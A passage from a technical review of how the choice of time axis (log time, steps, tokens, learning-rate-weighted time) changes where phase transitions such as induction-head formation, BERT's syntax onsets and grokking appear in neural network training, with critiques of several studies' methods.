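The same example supports using log time. The two rises are equally large, but in linear time the later rise is 1% as steep as the earlier. A tolerance set at 2% of the greatest slope would treat everything after the first rise as one plateau and miss the second rise. In log time both rises are equally steep, and the slope between them drops to about 8% of its peak, so one tolerance can work for both.

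Log time also magnifies noise late in training when checkpoints are evenly spaced. A 1,000-step gap covers about 70 times as much log time at step 1,000 as at step 100,000, so the same error in the LLC estimates makes the slope error about 70 times as large at the later step. Smoothing is therefore important. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same random numbers for the LLC estimate at each checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother, most noticeably late in training.

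The results in their language model fit this pattern. All five random seeds produced the same first four stages, but the fifth stage split further in three of them. The researchers drew no conclusions from these late splits because the estimates were noisy. The regression model showed the same five stages in all five seeds.

Some of Hoogland and colleagues' comparisons don't depend on the time axis. In the regression model, they also tracked the curvature of the loss landscape using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until about step 40,000. Both are turning points, which stay at the same step on any time axis, so the curvature turned first whichever axis is used. They found that the curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

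### Breaks in BERT's learning curves

The bend formula of Chen and colleagues compares the rise over the next Δ steps with the rise over the previous Δ steps. A log-time version would compare f(rt) − f(t) with f(t) − f(t/r), for a fixed ratio r.

The two versions differ most early in training. Suppose Δ is 5,000 steps. At step 25,000, the linear version compares a 1.25-fold increase in training time (from step 20,000) with a 1.2-fold increase (to step 30,000), so the two sides are nearly balanced in log time too. At step 6,000, it compares a sixfold increase (from step 1,000) with a 1.8-fold increase (to step 11,000). It can't date transitions before step 5,000.

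The rule for missing checkpoints can also restrict where the detector places the boundary. In the paper's example, Δ is 5,000 and the loss at step 50,000 is filled in from checkpoints at steps 45,000 and 55,000. If the filled-in value is the average of the other two, the loss changes by the same amount before and after step 50,000. The formula then gives zero, however sharp the real bend was, so the detector will almost certainly place the boundary at a step with a real checkpoint.

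The researchers applied the formula to two measures of BERT, a masked language model:

- The *structure onset* is the break in how accurately the model's attention patterns identify the word that each word modifies.
- The *capabilities onset* is the break in accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not.

The structure onset comes at the start of the steep loss drop described earlier. The attention measure spikes at that point, then levels off while the loss keeps falling. The capabilities onset follows. One measure of the model's complexity rises between the two onsets, although it declines for most of training. The timing is consistent across three random seeds.

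Switching to log time would probably not reverse this order. If a signal followed the S-curve above and went from 10% to 90% between steps 20,000 and 30,000, its sharpest bend would be at about step 21,100 in linear time and step 21,700 in log time. A shift of 600 steps could change the order only if the two onsets were very close together.

An earlier break is more sensitive to the choice of axis. When the researchers suppressed the grammatical attention patterns, the loss had a break at about step 6,000, which they call the *alternative strategy onset*. In log time, a linear window several thousand steps wide centered there extends much further before the break than after it. The learning rate was also still warming up at that step. The researchers report that this break came earlier under suppression than in normal training. Repeating the comparison in log time would help check whether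 that result depends on the axis.

Chen and colleagues tried a different axis, the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the model's parameters, and the transitions still appeared. This is good evidence that the transitions don't come only from counting time in steps, because the weight norm can grow quickly in one part of training and slowly in another.

The weight norm is an imperfect time axis, however. If it both rises and falls during training, several moments can have the same value. Even if it only rises, a transition will look more gradual when the norm is growing quickly and sharper when it is growing slowly. How far one onset leads the other also has to be measured again on the new axis, because that distance can change even if both transitions persist.

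### When the checkpoint number is the clock

Many segmentation methods take a list of readings and ignore their timing. They treat neighbouring checkpoints as equally far apart, so the checkpoint schedule determines the time axis.

Suppose a signal grows as ln t from step 100 to step 30,000, with no transition. A common method splits the readings into an earlier and a later group so that each varies as little as possible around its own average. With logarithmically spaced checkpoints, the best split is at about step 1,700, halfway down the list. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the best split for the same signal is at about step 6,400, so the difference comes entirely from the schedule.

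*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applies two such methods to a small language model trained on 100 million words. The checkpoints run from step 100 to step 30,800 and are denser early in training. For each of BLiMP's 67 classes of sentence pairs, the study tracks the gap between the model's perplexity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

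One method is a form of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For T checkpoints with readings x₁ to x_T, it picks the checkpoint i that maximises

| average of xᵢ₊₁ to x_T − average of x₁ to xᵢ |.

The other uses ruptures, a changepoint-detection library, to split the readings into groups with different statistical distributions. Both calculations weight each checkpoint equally, whether it comes 250 steps after the previous one or several thousand. The study also sorts the classes by comparing the first 30% of checkpoints with the last 30%. Because checkpoints are more closely spaced early in training, the first 30% of them cover much less than 30% of training.

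The average dates look reasonably close for two of the three groups.

| Model's preference | Classes | Average CUSUM date | Average ruptures date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences, early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Grammatical sentences, late only | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Ungrammatical sentences, early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The dates for individual classes are much further apart, and the two methods never give the same checkpoint. For one class of questions, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. For a class that tests causative verbs, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives step 8,200.

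CUSUM dates 18 of the 67 classes to step 350 and another 19 to step 20,000 or later. The form of CUSUM used here may explain many of these extreme dates. The usual version multiplies the difference between the averages by √(i(T − i)/T), which gives less weight to splits near either end. Without that factor, an average of a few noisy readings can easily produce the largest difference. Some of the early dates may still be right, because the perplexity gap usually starts near zero.

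The ruptures dates have the opposite problem. All 67 fall on just five checkpoints, between steps 3,450 and 9,750, so the averages for large groups were likely to be close. These averages are therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that a critical period of structure formation ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The sizes of the attention matrices are better evidence, since they began to differ between layers at around steps 4,000 to 6,000.

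The study chose CUSUM as its main method because it separated the three groups more clearly. CUSUM placed the late group's change significantly later than the others', but ruptures placed it at about the same time. A fairer comparison would weight each reading by the amount of training it represents, in steps or in log time, and then check whether the late group still changes later than the others.

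### How sudden transitions are

Singular learning theory, the mathematical theory behind the LLC, gives one reason to expect sudden transitions. It describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting and updates those probabilities as data arrive. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) describes a specially constructed case in which almost all the probability moves from one group of settings to another as the number of examples grows from 10,000 to 11,000. This shift is sudden on both linear and log axes because the data increase by only 10%.

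The theory also shows what makes the jump sharp. Leaving out smaller terms, a region of parameter settings becomes more probable as its free energy falls, where

free energy = nℓ + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose one region has a loss lower by Δℓ but an LLC higher by Δλ. The natural log of the odds in favour of that region is then nΔℓ − Δλ ln n. Near the point where the two regions are equally likely, the log odds change by Δλ(ln n − 1) per unit of ln n.

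If that point is at 10,000 examples and Δλ is 1, the better-fitting region's probability rises from 10% to 90% as the dataset grows by a factor of about 1.7. If Δλ is 10, the same rise takes only about 5% more data. The theory therefore predicts a very sharp jump when the two solutions differ greatly in complexity.

Real training may not behave this way. Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps from their current values, and the number of examples in the Bayesian theory isn't the same as the number of training steps. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them.

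Researchers disagree about how sudden these transitions are. Some expect most of them to take relatively few training steps, while others point out that the known transitions take up a sizeable share of training on a log axis, perhaps more than 5%. Both can be right, because a transition can take few steps and still cover a good deal of log time. The table compares four cases described earlier, with log time counted from step 1.

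| Transition | Steps | Length of run (steps) | Share of steps | Share of log time | End step / start step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, small models of Olsson and colleagues | 2,500 to 5,000 | 10,000 | 25% | 7.5% | 2 |
| The same token window in Pythia | 1,190 to 2,380 | 143,000 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 2 |
| Steep fall in BERT's loss | 20,000 to 30,000 | 300,000 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.5 |
| Grokking of modular division | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% | 17% | 10 |

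In Pythia, the induction-head window is very short in steps but covers almost 6% of log time. This window is a range taken from many models, so the change in any one of them could be faster. BERT's fall in loss takes about 3% of the run on either axis, less than the suggested 5%. Grokking takes most of the run in steps and looks sudden mainly because researchers usually plot it in log time.

A share of log time also depends on where the axis starts. If the axis starts at step 1,000 instead of step 1, BERT's share rises from 3.2% to 7.1%. The ratio of the transition's end step to its start step is a better measure of suddenness because it doesn't depend on where the axis starts or how long the run continues.

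An S-shaped curve doesn't need a sudden event, even in linear time. Suppose an ability needs m components, each of which improves as 1 − e^(−t/τ), and performance is the product of all m. The combined curve is

(1 − e^(−t/τ))^m,

which is steepest at t = τ ln m in linear time. With one component, it is steepest at the start. With four, it rises slowly at first and is steepest at 1.39τ, even though every component improved fastest at the beginning.

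This could explain some of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found. Their language model first learned to use the positions of tokens, then formed previous-token heads, and then the induction heads that depend on them. Each ability could improve quickly once the parts it needs are in place. In larger models, performance also averages over many such abilities, so their rises may combine into a smooth curve.

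### A claim to detect a transition in linear time

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition without using a log axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds and 600 epochs. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

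Several measures changed around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters after a long flat period, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250. The loss curves showed no obvious transition. Hong and Hong conclude that the change is a real feature of training and not an effect of log scaling.

The delayed rise in word length is good evidence against the simplest artefact, because a signal that approaches its final value exponentially changes fastest at the start on a linear time axis. The peak in incorrect words is less relevant to the choice of axis, since a peak stays at the same epoch in log time. Much of the earlier work they contrast with their own plots the abilities of different models against the logarithm of training compute, so its axis measures scale rather than time within a single run.

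Hong and Hong put most weight on the fact that several measures changed together. Two of the main ones describe how many correct and incorrect words appear in each window of 21 words. The index of dispersion is

D = variance of the count / mean of the count,

which is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare, independent events. The other measure, KL divergence, shows how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution.

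Over training, D fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 towards 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret this swap as a reorganisation in how the model forms words. But the same swap would happen if the model simply produced a growing share of correct words. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so

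D for correct words = 1 − p  and  D for incorrect words = p.

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The KL divergences would also change in the directions that Hong and Hong report. These measures may therefore all reflect the share of correct words, so their agreement is little evidence of anything beyond a change in that share.

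The decoding method could also make the change look more abrupt. Although Hong and Hong use continuous measures, they state that they generated the measured text greedily, always choosing the most likely next character. A small change in the model's probabilities can then change which character is chosen and alter everything generated after it.

The dates are also less precise than a 20-epoch window suggests. The number of different correct words rose fastest between epochs 250 and 400, and the paper describes epoch 300 as "approaching transition" and epoch 350 as within the transition band. It also uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, although an epoch is normally a full pass through the training data and can contain many steps. The evidence supports a delayed improvement in word formation on a linear axis, but the improvement may have lasted 150 epochs or more.

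The paper's example of the word "you" suggests that the underlying learning may be gradual. The model first produced mostly "y", then briefly "yo", and then "you". A three-letter word needs several correct predictions in a row, so its frequency can follow an S-shaped curve even if each prediction improves smoothly.

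## Counting training time in steps or in tokens

Linear and logarithmic axes both need something to count, usually steps or tokens. If each step processes B sequences of C tokens, then after U steps the model has seen

N = U · B · C

tokens, where B is the batch size and C is the context length. While both stay constant, converting steps to tokens multiplies every date by the same number. The steepest point and the sharpest bend of a curve stay at the same checkpoint, and the ratio between two dates doesn't change. Steps and tokens can disagree only if the batch or context changes during a run, or if researchers compare runs that use different ones.

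### Batches that grow during training

Many developers start with a small batch and enlarge it later. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) explains why this works. The critical batch size is the largest batch at which the loss still falls about as fast per token as with smaller batches. To measure it, Merrill, Arora and colleagues restarted two OLMo models from various checkpoints with different batch sizes and trained each branch for 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

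Large commercial models are also trained with growing batch sizes. According to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024), Nemotron-4 was trained with 384 sequences per step for the first 2.5% of its tokens, 768 for the next 2.5% and 1,152 for the rest. The first 5% of its tokens therefore took about 10.6% of its steps. For Llama 3 405B, the sequence length increased during training as well as the batch size.

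Increasing the batch size during training can create a boundary on one axis that is missing from the other. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 per billion tokens throughout training, and the batch size doubles from 1 million to 2 million tokens at step 2,000. The score's slope per step doubles there, so a bend detector would find a transition, but the score plotted against tokens is a straight line. A larger batch also changes training itself, because averaging over more examples makes each update less noisy. A boundary at a batch change could therefore be partly real, and a comparison run with a constant batch size would help show how much.

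Olsson and colleagues' two largest models began to use more tokens per step after step 2,048, just before the window in which induction heads form. If the number of tokens per step had doubled at step 2,048, the window would have lasted about 1,190 steps instead of 2,380, and the same change per token would have looked twice as steep when plotted against steps. The increase can't be the general cause of the transition, since the four smaller models went through it without such an increase.

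### A law for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues measured how batch size and context length affect when induction heads form. Their main model was a two-layer GPT-2 with 50 million parameters, which they trained on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters in seven settings each, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

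Each run they trained has 30 checkpoints. The first two are at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens. The rest come every 1 million tokens from 1 million to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, then every 100 million up to 1 billion.

They dated the transition with the first-knot rule described earlier, using three lines (for the flat start, the rise and the plateau) and the attention score of the model's best induction head. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, which left 35 models for the analysis. A regression on the logarithms of the dates gave

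U = T · B^(−0.37) · C^(−0.62)  and therefore  N = T · B^(0.63) · C^(0.38),

with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

By this law, doubling the batch makes induction heads form 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. Doubling the context makes them form 35% earlier in steps and 30% later in tokens. If two runs differ only in batch size, the one with the larger batch therefore forms induction heads first when time is counted in steps, but second when it is counted in tokens. Any batch exponent between −1 and 0 produces this reversal, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to −0.29. At −1, the heads would form at a fixed number of tokens, and at 0, they would form at a fixed number of steps.

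The law also helps explain why a transition can seem to happen at a fixed token count. Earlier work found that Pythia models of every size predict human reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens, which suggested that this amount of text mattered. But all Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, so 2 billion tokens is also about step 1,000 in each. When Aoyama and Wilcox trained GPT-2 models with smaller batches, the transition came at about 64 million tokens in some of them. They concluded that its timing depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens.

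*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) dates the emergence of induction heads to around steps 1,400 to 1,500 but suggests that they form once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. Training at a single batch size can't distinguish a token threshold from a step threshold. The study found that the heads kept developing when it masked 95% of the training samples in that window. This result is consistent with a gradual build-up over earlier training, but also suggests that steps matter even when they contain few tokens.

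### Token-weighted updates

Aoyama and colleagues combine the two counts into a third clock, which they call token-weighted updates:

token-weighted updates = U · B^(0.37) · C^(0.62).

On this time axis, induction heads should form at about the same value, T, in every run. A step with 512 sequences contains 32 times as many tokens as a step with 16, but it moves the run only about 3.6 times as far along the axis.

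They trained six of their settings with three random seeds each. The table converts their average dates to all three clocks.

| Batch | Context | Steps | Tokens (millions) | Token-weighted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 | 747,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 | 584,000 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 | 659,000 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 | 905,000 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 971 | 127 | 430,000 |
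| 512 | 1,024 | 813 | 426 | 601,000 |

The order in tokens is exactly the reverse of the order in steps. The latest date is 25 times the earliest in steps and 20 times the earliest in tokens, but only 2.1 times the earliest in token-weighted updates. The dates agree much more closely in token-weighted updates partly because the researchers chose the exponents to align runs like these. The remaining factor of two is still too large to determine the order of two events that are close together in different runs.

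A natural way to extend the law to runs with a growing batch would be to sum B^(0.37) · C^(0.62) over the steps. This is untested, because the law comes only from runs with constant batches.

### How far the law can be trusted

Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but both include the factor B · C, which raises the correlation because it varies enormously between runs. In a harder test, predicting the steps for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

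A single power law may also be the wrong shape. Aoyama and colleagues note that the date in steps changes little beyond a batch of 128, and compare this to the critical batch size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates an older formula for the trade-off between steps and tokens needed to reach a given loss:

(U/U_min − 1)(N/N_min − 1) = 1,

where U_min and N_min are the fewest steps and the fewest tokens that could suffice. At a fixed context, this is equivalent to

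U = U_min(1 + B*/B)  and  N = N_min(1 + B/B*),

where B* is the critical batch size. Well below B*, the number of tokens needed hardly changes with the batch, so tokens are the better clock. Well above it, the number of steps hardly changes, so steps are better.

The formula describes loss, but the induction-head dates roughly follow it. Fitted to the dates for batches of 16 and 512 at a context of 1,024, it gives a critical batch of about 54 sequences and predicts step 1,045 for a batch of 128. A power law through the same two dates predicts step 1,409. The measured date, step 971, is closer to the formula's prediction, but the checkpoints are too sparse to rule out the power law. The checkpoints on either side of the measured date are at 100 million and 200 million tokens, or steps 763 and 1,526 at this batch, and both predictions fall between them.

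Extra seeds don't solve this problem. The dates vary by only about 2% to 16% between the three seeds, but all three have checkpoints at the same token counts, so an error caused by the spacing would probably recur in each.

The formula implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the fewest tokens, but Schaipp points out that this conflicts with results for AdamW, a widely used optimizer. For a newer learning-rate schedule, *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a relation in which an intermediate batch needs the fewest tokens. The induction-head law also predicts ever fewer tokens as the batch shrinks, so extending it below the tested batches is risky.

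For Pythia, the law predicts a transition at about step 410, but the measurements described earlier show almost no induction at step 512 and a strong score by the next checkpoint. The prediction is therefore at least 20% too early, even though these models were used to fit the law.

The prediction is much less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which had a context of 8,192 tokens and a batch of 128, or about 1 million tokens per step. It places the transition at about 390 million tokens, but the observed window starts at 2.5 billion. Even the lower figure of 1 billion that Aoyama and colleagues cite from the same study is about 2.5 times the prediction.

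Two differences could explain much of this miss. The context is four times as long as the longest in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads by making the earlier token harder to find. The learning rate took 1.5 billion tokens to warm up, so the predicted date falls early in the warm-up, whereas Aoyama and colleagues warmed up their own models for 1% of each run. They also used the same peak learning rate for every batch size. Developers often raise the rate along with the batch size, which could change the batch exponent.

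In these data, model size clearly matters less than batch size or context length, though it could still have a moderate effect. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the step count at which the largest model forms induction heads runs from about half to 1.85 times that of the smallest model. All the models above 350 million parameters are also Pythia models with the same batch size and context length.

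The law covers only one transition. Aoyama and colleagues note that batch size had a similar effect on the attention heads that track grammar, but they leave open whether the same measure of training time would make the timing of that transition agree across batch sizes.

### Comparing boundaries across models

Comparing boundaries by fraction of training is also a problem because the fraction depends on when the developers stopped. Olsson and colleagues put the induction-head window at perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for their large models. Their small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the same window runs from 25% to 50% of the way through. Extending a finished run would move every earlier boundary to a smaller fraction without changing the transitions themselves. Fractions make more sense for events tied to a schedule that stretches with the run, such as the final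 learning-rate decay. If the batch size grows during training, researchers also need to state whether the fraction is of steps or of tokens.

Pooling boundaries by steps or by tokens works well if the models share a batch size and context length. If they don't, either choice can spread out boundaries for the same kind of event or line up boundaries for different kinds. Suppose one paper dates an internal change in a model with a batch size of 16, and another dates a behavioural change in a model with a batch size of 512. At the same context length, the first change is clearly earlier only if it comes first in both steps and tokens. It then also comes first on any time axis that multiplies steps by the batch size raised to a power between 0 and 1, including token-weighted updates. If steps and tokens give different orders, the answer depends on which time axis is appropriate for that pair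 of changes, which nobody has established.

Measuring both changes in each run and pooling the ratio of the times at which they occur is safer, because that ratio is the same in steps and tokens if batch size and context length stay constant during the run. The ratio can still vary between runs with different batch sizes. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated their regression for copying accuracy, the batch exponent was −0.59, compared with −0.37 for the attention score, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. At a context length of 1,024, the two fits imply that accuracy starts to rise after 3.2 times as many steps as the attention score with a batch size of 16, and after 1.5 times as many with a batch size of 512.

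These ratios are rough. The fits imply a ratio of about 4.6 at a batch of 16 and a context of 128, but accuracy is only slightly behind in the paper's example run with those settings. At Pythia's context length, the fits predict that accuracy would come first for batches above about 1,600, although it came second in all the experiments. Still, the exponents differ enough that an average lag across models may partly reflect which batch sizes their developers chose. Researchers can check for this by plotting the ratio against batch size before averaging it.

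## Weighting training time by the learning rate

Counting steps or tokens gives an update near the end of training, when the learning rate may be close to zero, the same weight as one at the peak rate. Learning-rate-weighted time, which some papers call intrinsic time, counts each step in proportion to its learning rate. If η_s is the learning rate at step s, the weighted time at step t is

T(t) = Σ η_s, with the sum running over all steps s before t.

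### From gradient steps to a clock

Plain gradient descent updates the parameters θ by the rule

θ_{s+1} = θ_s − η_s ∇L(θ_s),

where L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient flow is the continuous version of the same process:

dθ/dT = −∇L(θ).

A gradient-descent step with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(θ), which is about the change gradient flow makes in a short time η. Each step therefore corresponds to about η of gradient-flow time, and a whole run to about the sum of its learning rates.

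Gradient descent matches gradient flow closely only when the steps are small. Suppose the loss is ½hθ², a simple bowl with curvature h. One step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, while gradient flow over time η multiplies it by e^(−ηh). With h = 1, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 90% of θ, two steps at 0.05 leave 90.25%, and gradient flow over time 0.1 leaves 90.48%. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it, which never happens in gradient flow.

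### Lags during warm-up and decay

At a constant learning rate, weighting time by the rate multiplies every lag in a run by the same factor. A 1,000-step lead at a rate of 0.001 and a 10,000-step lead at 0.0001 are equal in weighted time, which matters when comparing grokking lead times between papers.

When the learning rate changes during a run, weighting time by it keeps fixed dates in order, as any increasing axis does, but changes the gaps between them by different amounts. It helps to divide the weighted time T by the peak learning rate, which gives the number of peak-rate steps, or how many steps at the peak rate would add up to T.

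During a linear warm-up over W steps, the first t steps are equivalent to about t²/(2W) peak-rate steps. If the warm-up lasts 10,000 steps, changes at steps 1,300 and 1,700 fall at 84.5 and 144.5 peak-rate steps. The gap between them shrinks from 400 steps to 60 peak-rate steps, but the ratio of the two dates grows from 1.31 to 1.71, because squaring the step counts squares their ratio.

The effect is much stronger late in a cosine schedule, a common choice in which the rate falls along half a cosine wave:

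η(x) = η_min + (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πx)/2,

where x is the fraction of steps completed. If the rate decays to zero, the last fraction y of the steps carries a share y − sin(πy)/π of the weighted time. For small y this is about π²y³/6, so halving y cuts the share to an eighth.

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another common schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the rate constant for up to 80% of training and lowers it only at the end. The table compares the schedules, excluding warm-up.

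| Schedule | Last 50% of steps | Last 20% | Last 10% | Last 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| WSD, linear decay to zero over the last 20% | 44% | 11% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Cosine, decay to a tenth of the peak | 24% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Cosine, decay to zero | 18% | 1.3% | 0.16% | 0.02% |

Suppose the learning rate follows a cosine decay to zero over 100,000 steps, and two detectors place a boundary at steps 92,000 and 97,000. Weighted by learning rate, these boundaries are about 40 peak-rate steps apart, whereas steps 10,000 and 15,000 are about 4,800 apart. If the rate decays to a tenth of its peak instead, the late gap is about 540 peak-rate steps. If boundaries within 1% of the total weighted time counted as agreeing, any two boundaries in the last 18,000 steps of the decay to zero would agree.

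Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps become extremely dense on this axis by the end of training. The first interval covers almost 1,000 peak-rate steps, and the last covers 0.08. Spacing 100 checkpoints evenly in weighted time would instead leave them too far apart late in training, with the last interval spanning about 18,000 steps.

On this axis, a signal's slope is its slope per step divided by the learning rate. A cosine schedule that decays to zero is at 2.4% of its peak rate when 10% of the steps are left, so a signal that drifts at a constant speed per step is 41 times as steep there as it was at the peak rate. A detector that looks for the steepest point would put a transition at the very end of the run, even though the signal only drifts steadily.

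### Predicting the loss from the schedule

Most training runs estimate the gradient from a random batch, so each update includes some noise. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate of η and a batch of B examples, the variance of this noise is proportional to η²/B per step. One unit of weighted time contains 1/η steps, so the variance per unit of weighted time is proportional to η/B.

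Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, used this result to derive a formula for the loss throughout training under any learning-rate schedule. They analysed kernel regression, which learns a weighted sum of fixed features. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

L(T) ≈ L_∞ + e(T) + ∫₀ᵀ K(T − u) [e(u) + σ²] · η(u)/B(u) du.

L_∞ is the loss that further training cannot remove. The second term, e(T), is the error on the part of the task not yet learned, and it depends only on weighted time. The integral adds up the noise from earlier updates. K is the fraction of that noise remaining after a further T − u of weighted time, and σ² is the noise in the training labels. Both e and K fall as powers of weighted time.

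Li, Wang and colleagues describe the same formula in terms of areas under the learning-rate curve. The total area determines how much the model learns, and the area after a given step determines how much of that step's noise fades before training ends.

The formula also describes larger models reasonably well. Li and colleagues fitted it to the loss of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted seven constants on a schedule that steps down twice in the last 20% of training, and the formula then predicted the loss under other schedules, WSD and cosine.

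When the learning rate drops, the noise term can shrink quickly while e(T) hardly changes. The loss then falls although the model has learned little new, and the fall looks almost vertical in weighted time. A loss-based detector may report a boundary there that a test of a particular ability doesn't show. That disagreement could be real, because the loss and the test result needn't respond to noise in the same way.

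### A clock that includes batch size

SignSGD is an optimizer that uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every parameter moves by η at every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, derived a similar formula for its loss, but with the weighted time

T = √B · Σ η_s.

The factor √B appears because the noise is usually larger than the true gradient. The sign of a component is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the average sign is proportional to the true gradient divided by the noise. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise, which doubles the average progress per step.

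In kernel regression, Wang and colleagues separated the loss into a learning term and a noise term under a cosine schedule, a WSD schedule and one in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. The learning terms follow different curves when plotted against steps but a single curve against weighted time. The fitted learning term is defined as a function of weighted time alone, so it has to follow a single curve, which makes this result weaker evidence than it looks.

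Their predictions are better evidence. The formula, fitted to the cosine and WSD runs, predicted the loss under the third schedule. They also trained language models with about 100 million parameters. For both SignSGD and Adam, a fit to batch sizes of 64 and 128 predicted the loss at 256. This supports the √B factor, though the test went only one doubling beyond the fitted batch sizes.

The induction-head law described earlier has a measured exponent of −0.37, which falls between the values these clocks imply. At a fixed learning rate, the SGD clock implies that the number of steps to a transition doesn't depend on batch size (an exponent of 0), while the SignSGD clock implies an exponent of −0.5.

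### Equal weighted time, different loss

Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, tested whether weighted time alone determines the loss. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters using plain SGD at a constant rate for 196,608 steps, then continued from that checkpoint in eleven separate runs. In each, the rate fell from its initial value η₀ as

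η = η₀X^(−ϑ), with X = 1 + (T − T_fork)/(1,024η₀),

where T_fork is the weighted time at the shared checkpoint. The exponent ϑ ranged from 0 (a constant rate) to 2. Every run stopped at X = 15, so all eleven covered the same weighted time. The loss curves still differed, with lower loss for faster decay and smaller gains at the largest exponents.

The runs also used very different amounts of data. The formula for the rate implies that a run lasts

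1,024 · (15^(ϑ+1) − 1)/(ϑ + 1) steps,

which is 14,336 steps for a constant rate and about 1.15 million for ϑ = 2. All runs had a batch size of 8, so the slowest-moving one read 80 times as many tokens as the constant-rate one. Lower noise and more data can't be separated here. The ratio B/η controls the noise, but it is also the number of sequences the model reads per unit of weighted time.

In a second experiment, Wang, Liu and Chen tested whether runs with the same B/η have the same loss at the same weighted time. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 5.2 billion tokens, then continued it in pairs of runs for another 1.3 billion tokens. For every g steps that one run in a pair took with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.005/g, the other took one step with a batch size of 16g and a learning rate of 0.005. Both runs used the same text in the same order. Their loss curves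 differed when plotted against steps but nearly coincided when plotted against weighted time.

The match is impressive because g was as high as 10, so a boundary in the loss could fall at very different steps in the two runs but at almost the same weighted time. But both experiments started from well-trained models and tracked only the loss, so they don't show whether an abrupt early change, such as the formation of induction heads, would line up equally well. The first experiment also used only one random seed.

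### Adding weight decay to the clock

Grokking is the transition for which researchers have tested this kind of clock most thoroughly. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each step. Once a network has memorised its training data, the gradient is small and weight decay does much of the remaining work. If it acted alone, the squared size of the parameters, V, would shrink by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² ≈ e^(−2ηλ) per step. Suppose the network generalises when V falls from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to some threshold V*. The delay is then

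T_grok − T_mem = ln(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ),

where T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which the network memorises and generalises. The clock is therefore λ times the weighted time, and the delay multiplied by ηλ should be constant as long as V_mem/V* is.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 using AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. They report that T_grok · ηλ averaged 9.58 across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and they describe the runs as following a common trend.

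That mean does not represent a typical run well. The spread around it is about 2.7 times the mean, and at η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the product is only about 2. In a separate sweep at λ = 2, only three of ten seeds generalised. They took about 43,700 steps on average, which gives a product of 87. A few runs like these probably raise the mean.

The clock works much better between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, where every seed generalised. The table uses the averages from that sweep, at η = 0.001. Its delays are approximate, calculated from the paper's normalised values.

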